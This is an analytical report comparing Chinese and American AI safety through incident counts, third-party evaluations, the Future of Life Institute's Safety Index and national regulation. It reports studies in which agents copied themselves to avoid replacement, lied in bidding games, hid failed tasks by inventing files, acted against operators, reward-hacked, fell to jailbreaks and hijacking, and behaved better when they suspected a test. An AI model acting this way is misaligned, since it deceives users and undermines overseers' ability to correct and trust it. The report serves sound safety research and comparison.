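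People in both countries under-report when an accurate count would hurt them, so undercounting is not unique to China's political system. An AI company has a similar reason to classify doubtful cases as minor if investors, customers or regulators punish it for each incident it discloses. A regulator that rewarded low counts could make this worse, as the death ceilings did.

Rosenman's team estimated the missing injuries by a method that could be useful for AI. Capture-recapture, which biologists developed to count wild animals, uses the overlap between two incomplete lists:

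Estimated total = (number on list 1 × number on list 2) ÷ number on both

Suppose a company knows of 60 incidents, outside investigators know of 40, and 12 are on both lists. The investigators have found 12 of the company's 60, or a fifth. If they have also found a fifth of all incidents, the total is 200.

The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. OpenAI's public list violates this assumption because the company has acknowledged some cases only after outsiders exposed them. Its private list from before those cases were exposed would be more useful. For China, researchers would need a list of incidents reported to the authorities and an independent list from victims, employees or outside testers, but neither is public.

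## What tests of Chinese and American models show

Testers can avoid some of the gaps in incident records by giving Chinese and American models the same tasks. They know how many attempts each model made, and developers cannot withhold the results. Outside tests are especially useful for Chinese models, because their developers publish few results. SemiAnalysis counted 857 Chinese releases, of which only nine had safety results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

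Some tests measure whether a model misbehaves, for example by lying about its work, when its user has asked for nothing harmful. Others measure whether its safeguards stop a user who wants to do harm. A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence about the other, because a model that refuses every question about weapons may still lie about having read a file.

### Misbehaviour that nobody asked for

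Reuters, in a review carried by The Straits Times, found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or pushed against limits placed on them. In one, from Fudan University, an agent based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 found information that it would be replaced and, without being told to, copied itself to another computing environment. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Reuters that these were "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems".

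Most of the cases come from controlled experiments, many designed to provoke failures, so they do not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Reuters was also looking for misbehaviour by Chinese systems, so its findings cannot show whether American systems misbehave less. Two of the studies are more useful for comparing the two countries because they tested models from both on the same tasks.

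*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents that bid against each other for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each agent was told what the client wanted and what its own firm could deliver. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the client, which was given only the bids. It also played an auditor, which was given the private information as well and marked the false claims.

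Nearly every agent lied, even when the instructions did not mention deception. DeepSeek's model made at least one false claim in 84 per cent of sessions, and Alibaba's and Moonshot's models each did so in 88 per cent. Among the American models, the figure was 86 per cent for xAI's Grok-4, 90 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 94 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.

The agents then reviewed how the bidding had gone, rewrote their own instructions and tried again. Reuters reports that deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for the Chinese models, measured by the share of conversational turns that contained a deceptive claim. The rise for the American models was 12 to 16 points. The share of sessions with any false claim rose by only 4 to 8 points across all six models, because it was already high. When the researchers steered the agents towards honesty, Gemini won every contract even though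 it deceived in fewer turns, about 40 per cent compared with 54 per cent before it revised its instructions.

This experiment does not support the idea that Chinese models are more dishonest, but it is a poor test of national differences. Ying and colleagues tested three American reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and three Chinese models that do not. If reasoning makes an agent lie more, that effect could have hidden a real difference between the countries' models.

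The second study did find a difference. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not complete as instructed, 40 of each of five kinds. An honest agent would have reported the problem. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which agents hid it, averaged over six Chinese and five American models:

| What went wrong | Chinese models | American models |
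|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | 73.8 | 49.0 |
| The file did not contain the answer | 82.5 | 69.0 |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was next to it | 67.5 | 37.0 |
| There was no tool for downloading the file | 81.7 | 60.5 |
| The file did not exist | 67.9 | 47.0 |

Some agents guessed an answer. Others wrote a fake file, saved it under the requested name and used it as their source. The researchers told Reuters that this differs from how AI models ordinarily make things up, because the agents had information showing that the task had failed.

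Over all 200 tasks, the Chinese models hid the problem 75 per cent of the time and the American ones 53 per cent. Every Chinese model hid it more often than every American one, but the closest two were only a point apart, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at 63.5 per cent and one of Alibaba's models at 64.5. Greater ability does not easily explain the American models' lower rates, since Meta's Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, hid the problem 54 per cent of the time.

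The test's design might explain part of the result. The researchers used Gemini and GPT-5 to help write the tasks and GPT-5 to grade the answers, and the three lowest rates belonged to models from Google and OpenAI. Guo and colleagues also learned from OpenAI's documentation that the company had trained GPT-5 specifically against deception. GPT-5 never hid that a file did not exist, but it hid the lack of a download tool in 72.5 per cent of cases, so the training seems to have worked only in some situations.

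Small changes in wording affected the results more than the country a model came from. Guo and colleagues added an instruction to three of the Chinese models to report problems and not to guess. The rate at which they hid failures fell by 33 to 48 percentage points, more than the 22-point gap between the Chinese and American averages. If a single instruction can reduce the rate that much, the gap probably reflects how developers train their agents to finish tasks, which they could change fairly quickly.

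In other tests, results differed more by company than by country. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten leading models in 35 scenarios, many of which threatened the agent's goals or its continued operation. On average, xAI's Grok 4.20 acted against its operators' interests 36.3 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 33.1 per cent, while OpenAI's models had moderately low rates. The rates were close to zero when there was no threat and no opportunity to misbehave. Alibaba's September 2026 comparison of GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 also found a difference between the two Chinese models.

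The American testing company Gray Swan (2026) published results on reward hacking in December. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates, between 0.7 and 9.5 per cent. Even among these, the worst model cheated more than 13 times as often as the best.

### Safeguards against malicious users

The best-known result on safeguards, and one of the oldest, comes from CAISI's September 2025 report on three DeepSeek models. Testers sent openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. The most secure of the three, R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

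CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent will read. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole login details.

These figures are now history, and CAISI's later work gives a more mixed picture. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost and had no safeguard results. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a Chinese model's safeguards in several ways:

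- GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
- It never refused during ten longer tasks in which it had to develop working attacks on software, and which did not state a malicious purpose.
- It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models.
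- None of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. It also held out longer against custom-made attacks than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American ones.

Less than a year after the DeepSeek result, a Chinese company had built an open-weight model that resisted public jailbreaks fairly well. The two evaluations used different tests on models from different companies, so they cannot show how much Chinese safeguards improved overall. But they are evidence against the view that weak safeguards are a fixed feature of Chinese AI. GLM-5.2 did worst on requests that looked like ordinary technical work, where misuse is harder to recognise than when a user openly states a criminal purpose.

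When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, UK AISI and CAISI found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks on software or a simulated network. Their report gives no comparable result for American models. It tested those models without their outer safeguards, so the results don't show how the versions customers use would respond to the same requests.

In these CAISI evaluations, "American" means OpenAI and Anthropic. The reference models in 2025 were three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 used only those two companies again. Results that include other American developers look quite different. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reproduces scores from a Stanford University project that runs the same tests on many models. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a score of 1 is the safest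 possible:

| Model | Country | HarmBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 0.47 |
| Grok-4 | United States | 0.40 |

On a second Stanford test of harmful requests, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 0.79, ahead of Google's model at 0.74 and Meta's at 0.71, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025). xAI's Grok-4 was last again, at 0.40. CAISI might have reached a very different conclusion about the two countries if it had used Grok-4 as its American reference.

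Concordia AI also found that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models were consistently low-risk. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in 2025 with a report on models from 15 developers around the world, tracks four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Concordia's summary, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, describes the two families as low-risk in all four. Only they always scored above 80 out of 100 on a test that used 31 jailbreaks. The risk scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax models rose and then fell for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, while Grok's rose sharply for loss of control.

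Concordia found little difference in safety between open-weight and closed models, except on biological risks, where open-weight models did worse. This weakens the argument that companies which publish their weights neglect safeguards. It does not show that open-weight models are equally safe to release, because these tests only measure how easily users can misuse a model through prompts. CAISI therefore treats its own results for open-weight models as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse them.

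### What a fair test must hold constant

In the tests above, the Chinese and American models often differed in more than the developer's country, most importantly in where they ran. CAISI tested the American models through their companies' online services, with all the safeguards the public gets. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding outer safeguards. CAISI warns that tests of the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

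Whether this is fair depends on what the tester wants to know. A criminal can download GLM-5.2 but has to go through Anthropic to use Claude, so CAISI compared what a criminal would face in each case. But its results combine the effects of a developer's training with those of the filters a service adds. To find out whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully, a tester should switch off the outer filters on both sides. To compare the products most customers use, a tester should go through both companies' own services. The provider's filters made a large difference in Concordia AI's shutdown test of a DeepSeek model.

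The models being compared should also be similar in ability. If two models agree equally often to help with attacks, the stronger one is far more dangerous, because the weaker one may fail to produce anything useful. Ability also affects unprompted misbehaviour. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. Comparing the safeguards of those two models would therefore be more informative than comparing GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of the newest American model.

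Models released months apart can reflect different stages in a company's work on safety. Stanford's table compared DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, with GPT-5, released that August. Concordia's risk scores rose and fell within one year, which suggests that a gap of several months can change the result.

Results can also depend on the language of the test. In July 2025 the media-monitoring company NewsGuard tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. The models repeated the claim or failed to correct it 60 per cent of the time in English and about 67 per cent in Mandarin, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. These were political questions, and the gap between languages may differ for dangerous ones. Still, testing only in English could miss weaknesses that Chinese users would meet, or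 favour American models, whose developers test most in English. NewsGuard's comparison with Western models was also uneven, because it put only two of the ten claims to them.

Test settings can also affect results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. To guard against such errors, CAISI first checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

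### The interests of the testers

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced its 2025 DeepSeek results by saying that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI therefore has a reason to find fault with Chinese models. It publishes its methods, which makes outright distortion unlikely, and it reported GLM-5.2's strengths as well as its weaknesses. The national interest is easier to see in its choice of what to study. It compares Chinese models with those of two of the most careful American developers and does not publish similar reports on Grok.

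The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry ministry, is a state tester with the opposite interest to CAISI's. It revised its safety benchmark in February 2026. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the new version covers deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, as well as older categories such as content safety. If the academy and CAISI tested the same models and published their results, any disagreement would help show how much the tester's nationality affects the scores.

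Test results deserve more trust when they are unfavorable to the tester's own side. Concordia AI, which works largely in China, rated two American companies' models as the steadiest. Guo and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese institutions and two of whom work at Alibaba, reported worse results for Chinese models than for American ones.

Testers also have commercial interests. Gray Swan does private evaluations for leading AI companies, though it funds its public tests itself and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy.

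### Models that recognise a test

The International AI Safety Report (2026) finds that some models can now distinguish evaluations from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly. Such models may behave better in tests than in real use. If models from one country detect tests more often, they will look safer than they are.

Suppose, for example, that two models each misbehave 30 per cent of the time when they believe a task is real and 5 per cent when they suspect a test. One suspects a test 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Their measured rates would be:

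- 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 per cent for the more suspicious model
- 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 30 = 25 per cent for the less suspicious one

The second model would appear two and a half times as likely to misbehave, though the two would behave identically in real use. More capable models are probably better at spotting tests, so this effect may favour the leading American developers.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less for some tests than for others. A broken file reader is a common problem and gives an agent little reason for suspicion, which makes the results of Guo and colleagues more believable. A scenario in which the agent discovers a plan to replace it looks much more like a test. Suspicion can also affect the results of safeguard tests, but this is less of a problem, because a model that refuses every suspicious request would also refuse most real criminals.

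### Whether the two measurements agree

The two kinds of test produce different rankings. The table below compares the second Stanford test with the two studies of unprompted misbehaviour. Where a study included two models from one company, the table shows their results as a range.

| Developer | Score for refusing harmful requests | Turns with deception in the bidding | Impossible tasks in which agents hid the problem |
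|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.93 | 64% | 46.5–50.5% |
| Anthropic | 0.90 | not tested | 63.5% |
| Alibaba | 0.79 | 52% | 64.5–77% |
| Google | 0.74 | 54% | 48% |
| Meta | 0.71 | not tested | 54% |
| Z.ai | 0.55 | not tested | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek | 0.48 | 40% | 76.5–77.5% |
| xAI | 0.40 | 36% | not tested |

Companies whose models were best at refusing harmful requests tended to have more deceptive agents in the bidding but more honest ones in the impossible tasks. Both patterns are tentative, because the table covers only a few companies and the tests often used different versions of their models. Still, the difference suggests that misbehaving unprompted is not a single trait. For example, an agent that lies to beat a rival may still admit to its user that a file would not open.

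The evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic have better safeguards than every Chinese developer tested, but not that American companies in general do. Among studies of unprompted misbehaviour, one found Chinese models worse, another found Chinese and American models about equal, and most of the others found larger differences between companies than between countries.

The two measurements also seem to be diverging. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it follows, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One plausible reason is that developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests by showing it examples of them, whereas cheating on ordinary tasks often earns a reward during training.

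## Whether safety practice varies more by country or by company

Tests show how finished models behave, but they reveal little about what a company does before release, such as whom it allows to inspect a model. The most detailed comparison of company practices across countries is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. As of early December, the latest edition was Summer 2026, published in July.

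### How the Index works

The Future of Life Institute selected nine companies. It looked for those that ranked high on a public leaderboard of AI models in April 2026 and were still investing in advanced systems, and it wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek from the previous edition, although DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time.

The Institute's staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators from company documents, research papers, test results, news reports and a survey they sent to the companies. The indicators fall into six domains:

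- risk assessment, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release
- current harms, which covers safety test scores, incidents and military use
- safety frameworks, the published policies for managing severe risks
- existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities
- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing

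Seven outside experts graded the companies against fixed standards rather than against each other. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains. An F is worth 0 points, a D 1, a C 2, a B 3 and an A 4, with smaller steps for plus and minus grades. The table also gives the scores from the previous edition, which came out in December 2025 and did not include Mistral.

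| Company | Country | December 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | China | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | – | 0.33 |

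The Institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so nobody outside can tell how much they disagreed. Small differences, such as Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba, probably mean nothing.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of 1.04, or about one letter grade. Counting Google DeepMind as British would reduce the gap only to 0.99. But the American scores span two letter grades, from 0.65 to 2.66, and xAI scores lower than two of the Chinese companies.

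A standard way to weigh the two kinds of difference is to split the variation in the scores into a part between countries and a part within them. Mistral has to be left out, because a single company cannot show how much the companies in a country differ. For the other eight, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The average of all eight scores is 1.393.
2. Squaring each company's distance from that average and adding up the results gives a total variation of 4.72.
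3. If every company scored exactly its country's average, the variation would be 5 × (1.784 − 1.393)² + 3 × (0.740 − 1.393)² ≈ 2.04.
4. Country therefore accounts for 2.04 ÷ 4.72, or about 43 per cent of the variation.

Differences among the American companies make up another 54 per cent, and differences among the Chinese companies only 2 per cent. On these scores, company matters somewhat more than country, but almost entirely because the American companies differ so much from one another.

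Labelling three of the eight companies "Chinese" at random would account for 14 per cent of the variation on average. There are 56 ways to choose the three, and five of them produce a gap of at least 1.04 between the two groups, in either direction. One of the five is the real division. Two others put xAI and DeepSeek together with either Alibaba or Z.ai. The last two label Anthropic, OpenAI and either Google DeepMind or Meta as Chinese, which makes the "Chinese" group score higher. Random labelling would therefore produce a gap this large about 9 per cent of the time (5 ÷ 56 ≈ 0.09). This result is suggestive, but researchers usually require a figure below 5 per cent.

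Even a smaller figure would not have established a general rule. The calculation only shuffles the country labels among these eight companies. It cannot show how other companies would score, because the Institute did not pick the eight at random from all American and Chinese developers. It left out Moonshot, MiniMax and Xiaomi, for example. Adding one Chinese company that scored as well as Google DeepMind would have reduced the gap to 0.73 and the share due to country to 23 per cent.

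Chinese companies probably differ from one another more than the three in the Index do. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, cites a Concordia AI review of ten major Chinese companies. Five had recently published a safety evaluation alongside a new model, though not with every release, and five had not. Labenz's impression was that large, established companies did more of this work than start-ups racing to catch up.

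The Institute concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one", citing the three failing grades, which went to one company each from the United States, China and Europe. The scores support calling the problem global, since no company did better than a C+. They give less support to the claim that it is not regional. One of the five American companies failed, compared with one of the three Chinese companies, and the American company scored higher in 13 of the 15 possible pairings of an American company with a Chinese one.

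### Whether two companies carry the American average

Labenz argues that OpenAI and Anthropic make American AI look safer than it is. Without them, he says, "a lot of the safety differential that gets reported would disappear", and the other American companies would have only a slim lead. He was talking about safeguards against misuse, not about the Index, and Anthropic sponsors his podcast. But the Index provides a way to check whether the same is true of safety practices more broadly:

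| Companies left out | American average | Chinese average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.78 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.33 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| The top two from each country | 1.33 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| The top and bottom company from each country | 1.87 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Most of the gap remains when both countries lose their top two companies. The second and third rows, which seem to prove Labenz right, remove top companies only from the American side. That would shrink the gap whatever its cause, because removing the best members of any varied group lowers its average. Removing only Z.ai and Alibaba would widen the gap to 1.31.

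One or two very high scores hardly affect the median, the middle score in each group. The American median is 2.01 and the Chinese median is 0.87, so the typical American company in the Index scores higher than the typical Chinese one. The gap of 1.14 is slightly larger than the gap between the averages.

Labenz's comparison is more useful for testing whether being American guarantees good practice. If US law or culture ensured a high minimum standard, the American companies below the top two would be well ahead of the Chinese ones. But Meta is ahead by less than half a grade, and xAI is not ahead at all.

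Evidence on safeguards fits his claim better. He cites Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI, who found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the hardest to jailbreak, Google's and xAI's easier, and Chinese models easier still. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also took the first seven places for avoiding reward hacking in Gray Swan's December tests. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9 per cent of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. Open-weight models from the American company Nvidia were among the worst, along with models from Z.ai and Moonshot.

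But the same tracker ranks models differently on agent hijacking, so which companies raise the American average depends on the danger. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best, with attacks succeeding in 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of cases, and Anthropic's were close behind. The most vulnerable was again an American model, from Nvidia, at 94.3 per cent.

### Whether the Index measures the same thing in each country

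The national gap means little without measurement equivalence between China and the United States. The letter grades for each domain give some idea of where problems might lie:

| Domain | American average | Chinese average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
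| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 |

These figures are approximate, because the letters round the underlying scores down and an F can stand for anything below 0.7. Even so, the gap in current harms, the domain that depends most on test results and known incidents, cannot be more than about half a grade. The largest gaps are in domains where the experts relied on what companies had published about their own testing and policies. Chinese companies may do less of this work, or may do it and publish less. The Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice.

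Information sharing raises the most obvious doubts. Five of its ten indicators record whether a company joined a particular pledge, code or survey, and Western governments or organisations led most of them:

- *The G7's reporting scheme for AI developers.* Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind submitted reports. None of the Chinese companies did, but the Index notes that they are not based in a G7 country.
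- *The European Union's code of practice.* The same three companies signed, as did Mistral. xAI signed one chapter and Meta declined. The Chinese companies took no public position.
- *The safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.* All five American companies signed, along with Z.ai and Mistral.
- *The Institute's own survey.* Four American companies answered, and so did Z.ai.
- *An October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.* Z.ai's chief executive signed. No leader of any other company in the Index did.

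These indicators do not always favour American companies, as the last one shows, and they cannot explain the whole national gap. Information sharing makes up a sixth of the overall score, so raising every Chinese company by a full grade in that domain would narrow the gap by only 0.17.

Whether a company answered the survey seems to matter more than its country. All five companies that answered scored higher than all four that did not. The same was true in December 2025, when, according to Future of Life Institute records, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai answered and took the top five places. Among the eight American and Chinese companies, whether a company answered in 2026 accounts for 54 per cent of the variation in scores, more than country does. Answering may raise a score directly, by giving the experts evidence they could not find elsewhere. Companies with better practices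 are probably also more willing to describe them. Either way, part of the apparent national difference may reflect how willing companies are to talk to an American non-profit.

The Institute tries to reduce bias by giving the experts a guide to Chinese regulation. It leaves them to decide whether companies are more likely to keep the voluntary promises common in the United States or to follow the draft laws and official standards common in China.

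The guide helps the experts interpret missing documents, but it creates another difficulty. In 2025 the experts praised Chinese companies for practices that the law required, such as labelling AI-generated content. In 2026 they criticised the same companies for "complete passivity" in leaving the most extreme risks to the government. Labenz suspects that Chinese companies and the government both see setting standards as the government's job, and that a company that published its own might seem to overstep. If so, a missing safety framework is weaker evidence of carelessness in China than in the United States. Z.ai's missing framework is still a failing, because the company promised in Seoul to publish one.

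The guide may also make Chinese companies look more alike than they are. Under incident reporting, it lists the same two passages about Chinese rules as evidence for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, and nothing about what each company does. The evidence for OpenAI includes the company's admission that no written policy required it to notify any outside body. Grading three companies on the same evidence makes their grades more similar, so country appears to explain a larger share of the variation.

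The experts' views could affect the results too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of the experts share its concerns. One of the seven, Zeng Yi, works in China. Mistral objected to Axios that the Index penalises open models, even though the businesses that run them can add their own safety controls. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have also published model weights, so any such penalty would affect these Chinese companies too and look like an effect of nationality.

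### How companies change while their country stays the same

Following the same company over time avoids some of these problems, because its nationality stays the same and national institutions usually change slowly. Between the two editions of the Index, Meta's score rose by 0.22 points and xAI's fell by 0.52. The Institute had added two indicators and changed some of its experts, but those changes applied to both companies, as did any change in American law. The fact that the scores moved in opposite directions therefore suggests that something changed within the companies themselves.

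Meta published a fuller safety framework, and the experts noticed a shift in its attitude to advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle. xAI received a failing grade for current harms, partly because of reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors. Meta also answered the survey for the first time in 2026, while xAI stopped answering it, so disclosure may account for some of the change.

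The scores of all three Chinese companies fell, DeepSeek's by 0.55, Z.ai's by 0.24 and Alibaba's by 0.11. As a result, the gap between the national averages grew from 0.83 to 1.04 in about half a year. Changes in the Index or in what companies disclosed are more likely reasons than changes in American and Chinese culture or institutions, which are unlikely to have moved that far apart so quickly.

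Some changes affect most companies in a country. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This supports the argument that competition pushes American companies to take risks. It does not show that Chinese companies resist such pressure better, because none of the three in the Index had published a safety framework to weaken. The Index's grades also poorly reflect the weaker promises. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− over the same period, apparently because the new version was more detailed, even though one expert thought the company's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

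Moonshot, which the Index does not cover, changed its practice within three months. The safeguards on Kimi K3, released in July, had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in government tests, and Forkast says Moonshot designed the model to allow help with developing attacks on software. In October, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data and exercises for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general programming skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without these measures. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

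China's political system and its habit of open release were much the same in October as in July, so neither can explain the change by itself. But the government had proposed export controls on hacking tools a week before the announcement. Moonshot must have chosen its training data before then, though it may have known the proposal was coming, since Labenz reports that Chinese AI companies deal with the internet regulator weekly and sometimes daily. The company may also have been responding to foreign criticism of K3.

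Despite the change in practice, K3.1 Pro scored higher than its predecessor on the hacking test, and Moonshot planned to publish the new model's weights by 4 November.

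## Whether national rules change what AI developers do

The timing of Moonshot's retreat on hacking skills does not show whether China's proposed export controls caused it. A rule makes AI safer only by working through five steps:

1. *Duty.* A legal text tells developers to do something, or to stop.
2. *Enforcement.* Officials can find out whether developers comply, and can make it costly not to.
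3. *Company practice.* Developers test more, wait longer or fix what they find.
4. *Model behaviour.* The finished system misbehaves less often, or helps fewer criminals.
5. *Harm.* Fewer people get hurt.

A national rule can fail to reduce harm at any step between the law and its effects. A company can write the document a law requires without changing how it trains its models, and a criminal refused by one model can turn to another. Evidence is also scarcer for the later steps, because laws are public and hardly anyone measures harm.

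### China: permission before launch

China's main binding rule is the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must assess its safety and file it with the internet regulator, which can delay the launch. The official chatbot standard requires the company to write a bank of test questions. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from this bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. The 5 per cent limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

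This procedure connects the first four steps more tightly than most AI rules do, because the duty is to measure how the model behaves. But it measures what a chatbot says, with political content listed first, and not what an agent does with a command line. Zhao notes in *China's new AI rules* that the 2023 measures gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents.

The 2023 delay shows that Chinese companies take the procedure seriously. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, 16 days after the measures took effect. Several competitors launched at the same time, and a Reuters report carried by CNA also notes that major products followed the rules. This timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. It is some of the clearest evidence from any country that an AI rule changed what developers did, although it shows only that they changed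 when they launched.

China's newer documents deal with agents more directly, but most of them are not yet binding:

| Document | Date | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | August 2023 | Yes, for services offered to the public |
| AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | It is law, but sets no specific duty for developers |
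| Implementation Opinions on agents | May 2026 | Mostly not by themselves; they prepare for binding rules |
| Regulation on AI companions | 2026 | Yes |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | No |
| National standard on agent safety | Being drafted | Yes, once adopted |

Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes the May guidance as "high-level opinions". City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that, under the guidance, agents in sectors such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while the industry will regulate itself where the risks are low. The authorities also plan to trace agents by giving them digital identities.

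The same guidance also promotes agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* reports that it lists 19 uses to encourage, from scientific research to public services. An official quoted in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) linked the guidance to a national target of more than 70 per cent adoption of agents and similar products by 2027. If the guidance halved the failure rate per run but the number of runs doubled, China would have as many failures as before.

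Framework 3.0 is voluntary. TC260, the standards body, wrote it under the internet regulator's guidance and released it on 14 September, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the China Daily interview *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng said that it "is not mandatory" but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry also described the framework's contents as recommendations.

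TC260 makes innovation "the first priority" in the framework's principles and also warns about agents that escape control. It criticises both open models and closed ones, whose safeguards outsiders cannot easily audit.

The framework could still matter through the standards that follow it. The Carnegie Endowment calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reports that by July, Chinese standard setters had published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools, and had approved a project to write the mandatory standard. Until that standard takes effect, Chinese developers have few specific duties to contain escaping agents, although they have plenty of official advice about them.

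### The United States: federal pressure and state laws

Federal testing of American models is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor test their models before and after release. Voluntary testing can work. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. But the government cannot fine a company that declines to take part.

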